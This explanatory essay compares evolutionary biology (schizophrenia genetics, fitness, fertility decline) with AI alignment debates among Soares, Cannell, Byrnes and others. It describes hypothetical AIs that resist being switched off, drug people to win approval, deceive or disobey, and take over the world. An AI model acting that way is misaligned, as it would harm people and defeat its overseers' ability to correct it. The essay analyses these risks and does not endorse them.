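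A harmful genetic variant can be common if the harm is small enough. For example, a variant might raise a person's risk of schizophrenia from 0.80% to 0.84%. Since the illness reduces reproduction by 65%, carriers would on average have 0.026% fewer children (0.0004 × 0.65), or about one fewer in every 3,800. If this were the variant's only effect and it were rare, selection would take almost 100,000 years to reduce it to a little over a third of its starting frequency, because most carriers never become ill and pass it on as usual. Selection can therefore act strongly against a severe illness but very weakly against most of the variants that contribute to it.

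When selection is weak enough, luck outweighs it. Some people have more children than others for reasons unrelated to their genes, and the variants they carry become more common. This is genetic drift. As a rule of thumb, it dominates when the strength of selection, *s*, is below 1/(2*N*), where *N* is roughly the number of people who breed. Geneticists often use 10,000 for the long-term human population, which puts the threshold at 0.00005. A variant that raised the risk of schizophrenia from 0.80% to 0.81% would be close to that threshold. Over thousands of generations, chance could make the variant common or eliminate it.

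*Genomic insights into schizophrenia* concludes that the combination of mutation, weak selection and drift is the most widely applicable explanation for the common genetic variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia. Studies find weak selection against harmful variants across almost the whole genome and little sign of selection in favour of risk variants, though balancing selection could still maintain a few of them. *Reproductive fitness and genetic risk of psychiatric disorders in the general population* tested whether genetic risk brings a reproductive advantage in 150,656 Icelanders who had none of five psychiatric diagnoses. It found none for people with a higher genetic risk of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Carriers of rare deletions or duplications that raise psychiatric risk had fewer children, even though they were not ill themselves.

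The brain is also an unusually large target for mutation. *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints* compared the results of genome-wide association studies, which look for variants that are more common in people with a given trait. These studies have found similar numbers of variants for schizophrenia, coronary artery disease and cholesterol level, but the schizophrenia variants clear the statistical threshold by a much smaller margin. After adjusting for the power of the studies, the paper concludes that mutations in a great many places can affect brain-related traits, and that selection against those mutations is stronger than for other traits. Faulty brains are therefore common despite this stronger selection.

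*Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints* cites recent work suggesting that selection mostly acts against new variants that affect the risk of schizophrenia, even those that lower it. Each variant tends to affect several traits at once, and most changes to a system that already works are harmful. So a brain with the lowest possible risk of schizophrenia might be worse in some other way.

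### Trade-offs and cliff edges

Ordinary anxiety is probably the clearest mental example of a trade-off. If running from a rustle in the grass uses 1 unit of energy and ignoring a lion does harm equivalent to losing 100, an animal does better to run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Near that threshold, an animal that follows this rule will panic needlessly about 99 times for each time it escapes a lion. Someone who saw only the false alarms might think its fear was faulty.

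Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who studies why evolution has left people vulnerable to disease, proposed a more dramatic trade-off for schizophrenia. In *Cliff-edged fitness functions and the persistence of schizophrenia* (2004), he suggested that selection for social intelligence had pushed human minds close to a point where they fail catastrophically in some people. He compares this to the breeding of racehorses, an example he repeats in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*. Breeding for speed made the cannon bone in the lower leg longer, thinner and lighter, until it broke easily.

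According to *Don't Fall Off the Adaptation Cliff*, such an effect requires that success fall more steeply on one side of the best value than on the other, and that chance make individuals with the same genes turn out differently. An invented example shows how this can preserve failures. Suppose each point of some mental trait adds one unit of reproductive success up to 10 points, and anyone above 10 has none. Development normally produces exactly the value the genes specify, but in 1% of people it overshoots by 2 points.

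Genes that specify 10 points give an average success of 0.99 × 10, or 9.9. Genes that specify 8 never produce a failure, but their average is only 8.02. Selection therefore favours the first set, even though one person in a hundred fails in every generation without any harmful mutation. If overshoots happened in 30% of people instead of 1%, the averages would be 7.0 and 8.6, and selection would favour the safer genes. The 1% case is the best one for Cannell's claim, because selection keeps a preventable failure when the other 99 people do so well.

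It is doubtful that the cliff-edge model explains schizophrenia. *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success* found no link between genetic liability to schizophrenia and number of children, although greater liability did seem to lead to more sexual partners. The paper treats this as evidence against the model, on the grounds that reproductive success should rise with liability until a person falls ill. Defenders of the model reply that selection should already have moved the average person to the best level of liability, where slightly more or less makes no difference. They are right about what the model predicts, but mutation and drift would also produce a nearly flat relationship, so the result doesn't support the model either.

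Merola still defends a mathematical version of the idea in *The cliff edge model of the evolution of schizophrenia*, written with Philipp Mitteroecker. Nesse continues to think that cliff edges matter for some diseases, but according to *The evolutionary genetics of schizophrenia*, he now attributes schizophrenia to a "wrenching transition", in which human ancestors entered a new social way of life to which their genes had not fully adjusted.

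*Genomic Variation, Evolvability, and the Paradox of Mental Illness* reviews several theories that mental disorder is a harmful side effect of the evolution of human intelligence or language, and finds that they lack empirical support. *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* dates the variants associated with psychiatric traits to a median of about 476,000 years ago, younger than the average for other traits. This could reflect a recent burst of selection for new mental abilities, or simply that the variants are harmful, since selection tends to remove harmful variants before they get old. Autism may turn out to fit the side-effect theories better than schizophrenia does. *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type* links autism's high prevalence to a type of nerve cell that changed unusually fast in human evolution.

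### Rivals, relatives and new surroundings

If psychopathy is an evolved strategy, frequency-dependent selection probably keeps it rare. *Bipolar disorder in an evolutionary framework* applies a similar idea to bipolar disorder, arguing that the many genetic variants of small effect that contribute to it are compatible with balancing selection for a range of temperaments. But these variants are equally compatible with mutation and drift, so they aren't evidence for one explanation over the other.

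Conflict within families is better established. In 1974 Robert Trivers pointed out that a mother is equally related to all her children, while each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Suppose that another month of nursing adds 3 units to a baby's reproductive success and takes 4 from a future sibling's. The mother's genes lose overall, but the baby's gain because the sibling's loss counts only half as much for them. A baby that screams at weaning may therefore be working as selection shaped it to.

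Genes inside one child can be in conflict too. A mother's later children may have a different father, so a gene that a baby inherited from its father can spread by making the baby demand more from her, even at those children's expense. Genes from the mother do better if the baby demands less. This conflict is probably why some genes are active only when they come from one particular parent, which leaves the child with a single working copy. If a cluster of such genes is missing from the chromosome 15 inherited from the father, the child has Prader–Willi syndrome, with weak sucking in infancy and later an insatiable appetite, often with intellectual disability and severe tantrums.

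Finally, a mind can work as it evolved to and still fail because its surroundings have changed. Power and colleagues note that most drugs of abuse are new in evolutionary terms. Heroin has existed for about 150 years, or six generations. Selection needs much longer than that to change complex traits substantially. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* found that a genetic score for light skin rose by 1.8 standard deviations over ten thousand years, one of the strongest trends among the 563 sets of results it examined. An addict's reward system may be working as it did in human ancestors, but the drug affects it more strongly than anything they ate or drank.

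### Which of these causes engineers would face

Copying errors are the easiest of these problems to avoid in AI. A computer can copy all the weights of a neural network exactly and check the result, so a good network doesn't accumulate damage as people copy it. Drift is not much of a problem either. Selection cannot reliably act on a disadvantage of one child in 20,000, but engineers can run the same test a million times and keep the version that does very slightly better, provided the test measures what they care about. And the weights of a network do not reproduce separately, so none of them can spread while harming the others, as a gene can.

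Mutation and drift are also the best-supported explanation for schizophrenia. Engineers can avoid these causes, so the most obviously faulty minds that evolution produces are poor evidence about AI. Cannell is right to set them aside, though this is the better reason for doing so. He is wrong only if he means that selection hardly acts against them.

Frequency-dependent selection could affect AI if many agents traded with one another and their owners kept copying the most profitable ones. An agent that exploited trusting partners could then prosper as long as such agents were rare. A company that trains a single model doesn't have such a population of competing agents.

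Engineers face trade-offs too, because no design method makes every good quality available at once. But they can decide for themselves how much weight to give failure. In the cliff-edge example, selection favors an average of 9.9 with one failure in a hundred over an average of 8.02 with none, because each failure loses only one offspring. A developer who thought that one failure might be a catastrophe could choose the safer design and accept a system about a fifth less capable. It is uncertain whether a company would do that if its competitors did not.

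Mismatch is the hardest cause of failure to avoid. People will use AI systems in situations their training didn't cover, partly because the systems will change how people live and work. Engineers can retrain a system in weeks, whereas selection takes millennia, but they have to notice the problem first. Until they do, the system has to rely on its old training.

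## Whether humanity is a success or a failure by evolution's measure

Heroin exploits a reward system that worked well for human ancestors. According to the best-known argument from evolution to AI, something similar has happened to human motivation as a whole, even in healthy people, and will happen to AI too. People who debate this argument mostly accept the same biology but disagree about whether humanity counts as a success by evolution's measure.

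### The argument from genetic fitness

The usual source is Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares is the president of MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors whose behaviour spread their genes.
2. The minds that resulted pursue proxies for this, such as good food, sex and status, and hardly anyone pursues genetic fitness itself.
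3. Once people were clever enough to change their surroundings, they used technology to get the proxies without the fitness.
4. Training also selects AI systems by how they behave, so a trained AI will pursue proxies too, and these will come apart from what its developers wanted once it can change its own surroundings.

Soares points out that apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. They couldn't do either for the sake of their genes, because they can't understand how eating and mating help pass those genes on. Humans can understand this, but they still act on the old motives and "invent condoms".

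Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* had asked years earlier why evolution gave people any motive besides genetic fitness, when a brain that cared about nothing else looks like an obvious improvement. A grandmother with such a brain would babysit until she was too ill to be worth feeding, and then kill herself. Part of the answer is that hunger and lust had to work in animals with no idea of heredity. By the time people understood natural selection, in the nineteenth century, they had already inherited these motives.

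An AI with odd goals is much more dangerous if it is also very capable, and Soares argues that capability carries over to new situations better than goals do. If an engineer has a false belief about bridges, a bridge falls down and the engineer learns of the error. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs. Nothing comparable happens to goals. A man who prefers video games to grandchildren isn't mistaken about the world, so no experiment will change his preference.

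Soares imagines a company that trains its AI in games and simulations. The AI lets certain characters remove it from a game, gives good answers to moral questions and seems easy to direct. Then it becomes able to master subjects far outside its training, but its willingness to be switched off does not carry over, because staying on helps with almost any goal. Soares calls this transition a "sharp left turn".

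*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) makes the case using food as an example. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), selection favoured people who liked sugar because it contains energy, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains none. An AI that learned to win human approval might likewise discover that drugged people express more happiness. Or it might acquire a stranger preference in training and satisfy it with something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

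The book's other example, the peacock's tail, fits the argument less well because it doesn't show an animal drifting away from fitness. The tail is a burden when a predator attacks, but peahens prefer males with impressive tails, so it helps spread the male's genes. The example does show how hard it would have been to predict what selection would produce.

Hardly anyone disputes that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. In the comments on Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Byrnes separates this from the harder question of how likely an AI is to fail catastrophically if developers train it to achieve something and take no special precautions. He puts the probability at about 50% for the kind of AI he expects, and thinks Soares would put it at about 90%. Byrnes doesn't think evolution helps much in choosing between such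 figures, but Cannell thinks it does, and that it supports the optimists.

### Cannell counts people

Cannell measures success by roughly the number of copies of human genes in the world. By that measure, he says, humans are more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical species of great ape. The figure is about right, since there are more than 8 billion people and probably fewer than half a million members of any other great ape species. He accuses Soares of the "naive engineer fallacy", criticising one detail of a design without noticing how well the whole performs.

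In Cannell's view, a real failure would be a species whose intelligence led it to stop reproducing and die out. If that had happened, archaeologists would have found the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants, but they have found none.

He still considers individual failures irrelevant, and he doesn't think it was a mistake to give people proxies. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and can't calculate how each meal will affect a person's descendants, so a good set of proxies is the best design available. He also thinks many people come closer to wanting fitness than Soares allows. His examples are noblemen obsessed with their bloodlines and an imaginary Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin.

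In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell gives a more formal version of this argument. Let *E* be the score of the state of the world by evolution's measure, and *B* its score by the measure human brains use. For about ten thousand years, people have been changing the world mostly to raise *B*. If the world they made also scores very high on *E*, the difference between *B* and *E* can't have done much harm.

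This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an imperfect proxy must quickly lead to disaster, but it is less useful as a forecast. Cannell's opponent in the dialogue, who writes as TekhneMakre, points out that people acquire technology for many reasons, and that a more powerful species will be more numerous for a while whatever it wants. Similarly, an embezzler who takes over a company may run it well for years, because a successful company has more to steal, and the accounts from those years would look the same as an honest manager's.

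Cannell answers that saying "for a while" assumes the failure that the pessimist is trying to prove. He is right that nobody has observed such a failure. But what people want today is also evidence, and we can ask what they would do if they could replace their children's DNA with something else. Parents would probably go on loving children who gave up their genomes, and *A lot of people want kids*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that most would eventually choose the replacement if it kept their children from ever falling ill. If so, parental love is not a desire for genetic fitness.

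The lack of ruined cities is weaker evidence than it looks. A commenter replied to Cannell that intelligent species may often fail in this way but be very rare, or may usually move beyond biology. If humans are the only species on Earth that has ever built cities, we can infer very little from the lack of ruins about how often such species fail.

### A gene that spreads while the population shrinks

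TekhneMakre also objected to counting copies at all, arguing that natural selection promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, regardless of the total number of organisms.

A commenter on Cannell's post asks which of two genes would spread in an imaginary species. Organisms with gene A reproduce slightly more than those without it, but each copy of A makes every organism in the species reproduce slightly less. Organisms with gene B reproduce slightly less than those without it, but each copy of B makes every organism in the species reproduce slightly more.

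Suppose that a share *p* of the population carries A and that offspring take after their parents. Let *a* be the carriers' private advantage and *c* the harm to everyone if all of them carried the gene. Then a carrier has (1 + *a*)(1 − *cp*) surviving offspring on average, and a non-carrier has (1 − *cp*). The share of carriers in the next generation is

*p*(1 + *a*)(1 − *cp*) / [*p*(1 + *a*)(1 − *cp*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *cp*)] = *p*(1 + *a*) / (1 + *ap*).

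The harm, *c*, cancels out because it affects carriers and non-carriers equally, so it has no effect on which of them becomes more common. If *a* is 5% and *c* is 10%, A rises from 1% of the population to 99% in about 190 generations. By then the population is shrinking by more than 5% per generation and, if nothing else slowed the decline, would have lost over 99% of its members. Gene B would disappear even though everyone would be better off if they all had it.

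Something similar happens in forests. Trees spend a lot of energy growing trunks, largely to escape each other's shade. If all the plants stayed low, they could put that energy into seeds, but the first one to grow a trunk would shade the rest.

Cannell replies that a gene could reduce a population from 1 million to 10 and still get a perfect score for relative frequency, as long as all 10 survivors carried it. That would be a failure for the species, but selection could still produce it.

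His better reply is that selection also acts on groups and species, so populations full of genes like A tend to die out. This happens, but species die out or split far less often than individuals reproduce, so selection between species has had fewer chances to shape complex traits. Cannell mentions the defences that genomes have against stretches of DNA that copy themselves and harm the body. Another commenter points out that these defences can evolve without selection between groups, because other genes in the same body benefit from stopping the copying.

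A large population isn't proof that a species has done what selection favoured. If success is measured by relative frequency, humanity as a whole has no score, because the shares of all the rival variants of a gene always add up to 100%. This measure therefore can't support Cannell's view that humanity is a triumph or Soares's view that it is a failure. Soares can only say that most individuals pass up obvious chances to increase their own share.

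Cannell thinks this is nitpicking, since humans haven't scored zero on any sensible measure. He is right that they haven't, but showing that humans have not died out is much weaker than showing that evolution solved alignment.

The reasons the population grew are better evidence for his side. There were about 1 billion people in 1800, and genes can't have changed enough since then to account for the other 7 billion. Around four in ten children died before the age of five in 1800, compared with fewer than one in twenty now. People developed vaccines and clean water supplies partly because they could not bear to watch their children die. Parental love evolved long before anyone could do much about smallpox, and when medicine gave parents new ways to keep their children alive, they used them. In this case, technology made a proxy, parental love, better at producing the result it evolved for,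 which was surviving children.

### Other ways to describe what evolution selected

In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace proposes a broader measure than a count of genes. In her view, natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including rocks at the bottoms of mountains and ideas that people remember. She thinks humans may well spread to other stars and last for an extremely long time, although she also sees a large chance that they will destroy themselves first. If they do spread and last, she thinks they will have done astonishingly well at existing, with urges that were useful in 200,000 BC.

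Commenters objected that this was group selection under another name, and that an individual's genes can spread while its group heads for extinction. Her measure is also little reassurance about AI, because an AI that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with copies of itself would be extremely good at existing. Survival helps with nearly every goal, so a mind can survive without keeping the goals its makers hoped for.

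Kaj Sotala objected in 2023 to the argument's opening step. He says that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the target. If a breeder allows only pale moths to mate, the genes for paleness will have high fitness, but it would be odd to say that she is breeding for fitness rather than for pale moths. In nature, birds and soot determine which colour selection favours, and that colour changes. Dark moths did better in England's sooty industrial cities, and pale ones recovered when the air became cleaner.

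*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports Sotala on the definition. It compares four major concepts of fitness and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, which explains why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

If selection favoured particular traits, we should ask whether people still have them, and Sotala thinks they mostly do. People still want sex and children, and still protect the children they have. They have always weighed children against other things. Foragers have to carry their infants from camp to camp and tend to have smaller families than farmers, whose children can work. Some foraging peoples practised infanticide long before modern contraception. The pill therefore made it easier for people to limit the size of their families, which they already did.

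Sotala is persuasive about human motives, but the moth example doesn't completely remove the original target. The colour favoured by birds and soot changed, but it was always the one that helped moths survive and reproduce, whereas a breeder could prefer either on a whim. Pessimists can also agree that human drives have changed little, because their complaint is that the same drives now have different results. Sotala accepts that this can happen but rejects the stronger claim that human history shows such drives swerving catastrophically off course.

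Choosing the target after seeing the result is risky. TekhneMakre notes that if we declare that whatever a search produced was its target all along, misalignment becomes impossible by definition. Grace's measure comes close to doing this. Sotala's is safer, because biologists can often work out what a trait did for its owners without looking at modern people. AI developers can do better still by writing down what they want before they start.

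### The story of Ev

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes replaces evolution with a designer, a demigod called Ev. She builds human beings 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to spread their genes about as well as possible. She gives them a powerful way of learning and a set of innate drives that, for example, make injury hurt and sugar taste good. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she wants, and leaves. In 2025 she returns to check on them.

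Ev finds people drinking Coca-Cola and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Others take drugs to change the drives she gave them, such as Ozempic for hunger, or hormones to prevent pregnancy. Ev may have partly foreseen this, since a few contraceptive methods and mind-altering plants existed where she ran her tests, but she is unlikely to have predicted the details.

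Cannell and Grace would say that Ev, a fictional designer who stands in for evolution, should be pleased with humans because they are numerous and may settle the galaxy. Byrnes replies that whether she is pleased has no answer, because she is fictional and several different goals could have led her to build exactly the same people.

| What Ev might have wanted | Her tests in Africa | The world today | People replace their DNA | AI replaces people and settles the galaxy |
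|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies of human DNA | Good | Very good | Disaster | Disaster |
| Many people whose hereditary information survives in some form | Good | Very good | Good | Disaster |
| A lasting civilisation that began with humans | Good | Good | Good | Possibly good |
| Each person spreading their DNA about as well as they can | Good | Poor | Disaster | Disaster |

Ev's tests would have looked equally good whichever goal she had. Byrnes makes a similar point in the comments on Cannell's post. Evolution so far is what we would expect from a process that rewarded copies of DNA, but also from one that rewarded copies in accurate simulations, or in any molecule that does the same job. So we can't tell from the past which of these to use to judge a future in which they differ.

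The argument about whether humanity is a success is partly about what Ev wanted, and nobody can settle it. But whatever she wanted, she couldn't foresee what people would do with their drives and learning process, even though she chose every drive and designed the process herself. Byrnes expects AI developers to be in a similar position, especially if their systems can come up with ideas, judge which are sound and build on them without help. Such a system would keep creating situations that nobody had tested.

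Some surprises, like vaccines, might thrill Ev, and she would also recognise plenty, such as parents who adore their babies. Byrnes agrees that people's strongest values still centre on other people. He thinks this may be partly because technology can't yet satisfy social drives as well as it satisfies a taste for sugar, and he worries that much better artificial friends could change that.

Ev also made her task harder by staying away for 100,000 years. AI developers can watch their systems, question them and intervene. Byrnes thinks this makes a large difference as long as people can keep up with what the systems are doing, but he doubts people will always be able to.

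### How many children people have

The United Nations estimated that women worldwide had an average of 2.25 children in 2024, down from about five in the 1950s. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, the rate at which a population with low child mortality replaces itself. South Korea's rate was 0.75 in 2024. *A lot of people want kids* shows that births per woman declined in every region between 1950 and 2023, from three or four to two or fewer in the most industrialised regions.

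According to the United Nations, about 966 million women were using contraception in 2021, roughly half of all women aged 15 to 49. Cannell points out that devices like condoms go back perhaps 5,000 years, but modern methods are far more reliable.

This evidence favours Soares less than it first appears to, because evolutionary success depends on how many children survive. For most of history the human population barely grew, so the average woman can have had only slightly more than two children who lived to become parents themselves. The rest died young. Today women average 2.25 births worldwide and most children survive, so by this measure women are about as successful as their distant ancestors. The exception was the period in between, when child mortality had fallen but birth rates had not yet.

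The stronger evidence for Soares's view is that people reproduce far less than they could. Families in rich countries could feed far more children than their great-grandparents could, yet most choose to have one or two, or none. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would pay to donate sperm, but sperm banks have to pay them.

Selection will tend to reverse the decline if nothing else changes. People who have many children pass on more copies of their genes, so if a liking for large families is partly inherited, it should become more common. Researchers can already detect selection on traits related to fertility. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues (2011) studied church records from Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec. Women's age at first birth fell from 26 to 22 over about 140 years, and much of the change appeared to be genetic. Iain Mathieson and colleagues (2023) found 43 regions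 of the genome associated with how many children people have or whether they have any.

Selection on family size is slow. In Iceland, Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) found that people with a higher genetic score for education had fewer children, and that the average score had fallen by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, it would take a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. South Korea's fertility rate, by contrast, dropped from about six children per woman to below one in little more than sixty years. Customs and technology can change family size many times before selection makes much difference, so it would be rash to count on selection to restore the link between what people want and the spread of their genes.

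By these figures, the proxies humans pursue have partly diverged from fitness but have not come close to destroying it. A pessimist can reasonably expect the gap to grow, because people keep finding new ways to get what they want, but the predicted catastrophe has not happened yet.

### What would have to carry over to AI

The fact that people use condoms is not enough to justify pessimism about AI alignment. Humans have had agriculture for ten thousand years and powerful technology for about two hundred, and their drives, though imperfect proxies for reproduction, have so far led to billions of copies of human genes. An AI whose aims served its developers equally well for that long would be a remarkable success. Pessimists therefore have to show that an AI's aims would diverge from its developers' wishes faster or more completely than human drives have diverged from reproduction, and that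 nobody would correct them in time.

Soares's reason is that skills improve through contact with reality while goals don't. The opposing side, as Byrnes summarises it, replies that goals can carry over more easily than skills. For example, most people don't know how to make a new plague, but they are quite sure they don't want one. If an AI learned such preferences and really cared about them, they could guide it in situations nobody had anticipated. Pessimists would have to show that training produces something shallower. Human evolution can't settle this, because natural selection involved no attempt to teach anyone what was being selected for.

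Optimists have to justify judging the outcome by the whole population. One sufficiently powerful AI could do enormous harm even if thousands of others behaved well. Counting how many AIs exist, or how long they last, would not measure that harm.

Cannell's answer in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* is that large populations average out their members' errors. He thinks a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every individual in it is not. This can work if the errors are independent. Suppose that each AI's aims differ from what people want by a random amount with variance *σ*², and that the errors of any two AIs have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the average error among *N* equally powerful AIs is

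*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*].

If the errors of 10,000 AIs are uncorrelated, the group's typical error is a hundredth of one AI's. If the correlation is 0.25, the group's typical error never falls below half of one AI's, however many AIs there are. Copies of the same model would share nearly all their faults, so adding more of them would hardly help. The formula also assumes that the errors are centred on what people want. If training pushed every system in the same wrong direction, the average would be wrong too.

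Cannell accepts that his comparison breaks down if a single AI suddenly takes over the world, which he likens to one medieval person gaining unlimited magical power. He gives a 50 to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, and agrees that this is a frightening level of risk. He considers such a takeover unlikely and expects power to be spread among many AIs.

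## What one good mind proves and what a failure rate proves

Cannell's comparison with a broken laptop rebuts only the claim that an aligned mind is impossible. One person who is both clever and kind disproves that claim, however many people are cruel or deluded.

Pessimists mostly disagree with Cannell about how likely engineers are to make such a mind, and how reliably they could do it again. In 2016 Samsung recalled about 2.5 million Galaxy Note 7 phones after 35 reports of battery faults, about one phone in 70,000. The faults showed that this model failed too often for something people take onto planes, though nobody concluded that phones were impossible.

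A single success is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose a process makes good minds with probability *r*, and one mind picked at random turns out to be good. If *r* were 5%, this would still happen one time in twenty, so we can say with 95% confidence only that *r* is at least 5%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a thousand fail, we would have to examine about 3,000 random minds and find no failures, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. If we instead picked the mind because it was the best of billions, we could conclude only that *r* is above zero.

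Cannell's optimism in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* is justified only if engineers are likely to succeed and, if one failure could be a disaster, only if they would succeed nearly every time. Pessimists who say only that nobody has yet given good reason to expect such reliability have much less to prove. Those who predict failure need a failure rate, and they can't simply use the human one, because human minds come from a different process.

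### Whether the good mind exists

Cannell's ideal specimen is a cross between Jesus and John von Neumann, or the reader's preferred equivalents, but no such person is known to have existed. Von Neumann is a model only of intellect, since he reportedly wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus turns down an offer of all the kingdoms of the world, so we don't learn what he would have done with that power.

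Great intelligence and great goodness may still be compatible. Suppose one person in a million is as clever as von Neumann, one in a million is as good as Cannell's ideal, and the two traits are independent. Then one person in a trillion has both. Cannell puts the number of human lives so far at about 100 billion, so the expected number of people with both traits is 0.1. We would probably have seen nobody with both even if nothing prevents the combination. The ideal is therefore a reasonable aim, but it is a conjecture rather than an existence proof.

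Many bright people treat others well, but they live among people of similar ability who can argue with them, refuse to work with them or call the police. Developers of very capable AI want to know how a mind would treat others if nobody around it could match it.

Cannell expects to leave most human emotions out of an AI, and suggests that a person without fear, anger, jealousy, pride, envy or sadness would still have the core of humanity. Leaving them out might remove some causes of cruelty, but it might also remove something useful, since the psychologist David Lykken traced psychopathy partly to a lack of fear. Either way, we can infer less about an AI from the goodness of actual people the less the AI resembles them.

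### What people do with more power

Many rulers have been brutal, but ruthless people are more likely to seek power, so it is hard to tell whether power changed them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and made 162 of them leaders. Some leaders had one follower and some had three. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide real money. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A generous option cost the leader 10 points and gave followers more. A selfish option gave the leader 50 extra points but cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders also had a very selfish fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost the followers 180.

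Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated this design with students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table shows the share of leaders who chose a selfish or very selfish option. The figures for the earlier experiment are estimates from a statistical model, and those for the later one are simple counts.

| Followers | Options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
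|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

In both experiments, leaders with the fourth option were more often selfish. Having more followers made a difference only in the first. In the second, the effect of the fourth option lost statistical significance when Giurge and colleagues put back some leaders they had left out because their sessions were too small for anonymity. The researchers suggest that leaders may behave better when they can tell whom they are hurting.

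Bendahan and colleagues think power makes people care less about breaking social norms. The payments offer a simpler explanation. The fourth option triples what a leader can gain by being selfish, and having three followers reduces each victim's loss from 60 points to 20. A leader whose values never changed might therefore turn down the smaller gain but take the larger one. This explanation is no more reassuring about AI, because it means a mind with the same values can start behaving worse when it gets new options.

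In a second, longer experiment, Bendahan and colleagues had 168 leaders make fifteen decisions. Beforehand, they asked everyone what a responsible leader would do. Only 3% named the selfish option, and everyone learned the result. After the fifth decision, 72 of the leaders got two more followers, and after the tenth they could also choose the very selfish option. Excluding the few who had endorsed selfishness at the start, 47% of the leaders with low power never chose a selfish option in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19% of those with high power.

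Leaders in the high-power group also became more selfish as their power grew. Bendahan and colleagues estimated how likely a leader was to be selfish in all five rounds of a stage. For the high-power group, the figure was 20% at first, 25% once they had more followers and 39% once they had the new option. For the other leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

Leaders who scored high on a questionnaire about honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty weakened the effect of power. If a company promoted its most honest employees, it would probably get better managers, but they might still become more selfish as their power grew. Power affected leaders with high testosterone more than twice as strongly as those with low testosterone, so a trait may matter much more once someone has power.

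In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) studied people who enforce rules on others. They put 384 participants into groups of four to play a thirty-round game. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and could pay some into a common fund, which returned half a token to each member for every token paid in. The group did best if everyone paid in everything, but each member did best by paying nothing. One randomly chosen member of each group could fine the others at no cost throughout the game. Hoeft and Mill called a fine abuse when the person fined had paid in more than the person who imposed it.

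Of the 96 punishers, 83% did this at least once, and about six in ten did it in more than ten rounds. Some could impose fines of up to 30 tokens a round in total, enough to make holding back money pointless for the others. Others could impose up to 120, enough to wipe out everyone else's earnings. Abuse grew faster among the more powerful punishers when their own payments were secret. When the group could see what each member had paid in, the average gap between what these punishers demanded and what they paid fell from 8.5 tokens to 4.0. The group could not fine them back, so visibility alone seems to have restrained them. It made no clear difference to the less powerful punishers.

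Wider reviews have had mixed results. *Differentiating the Effects of Power and Status on Unethical Behavior* (2023) combined 132 samples and found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour and status with less. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from 14,871 people and found that making people feel powerful had no significant effect on how much they helped others. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, experiments in 2024 found that power could increase or reduce cheating, depending on what people had been thinking about it beforehand.

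Some of the Swiss students kept to their principles throughout, so power doesn't ruin everyone. But we can't infer how someone will use great power from how they behave with a little. The experiments gave students control over a few others' pocket money, and nobody has tested what a person would do with control over everyone. The human response to power may also have evolutionary causes that an AI would lack.

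### Minds that can change themselves

A very capable AI might also be able to alter its own motives. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse, because he doesn't want anyone to die and can see that taking the pill would lead him to kill. A mind with good aims therefore has a reason to protect them.

This works best when the change is large and its effects are obvious. If a mind accepts a hundred useful upgrades that each also reduce its concern for others by 1%, it ends up with 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original concern. It might have judged each loss too small to matter, or failed to notice it. People drift like this too, but slowly, and friends sometimes point it out.

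### Settling for approximate alignment

Developers may not need a perfectly aligned AI. Cannell asks only for approximate alignment and warns against rejecting a good solution because it isn't perfect. Minai (2025) goes further, arguing in *Bounded Alignment* that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle. A useful general agent, even a robot waiter, needs to act without constant instructions, invent plans and keep learning. The same abilities would allow it to deceive and disobey.

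Minai adapts the term "bounded alignment" from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that real decision-makers settle for good-enough choices because they can't work out the best one. An agent has bounded alignment if almost everyone it deals with or affects finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time. Minai thinks we should expect no more of AI than we do of well-behaved people and trained animals.

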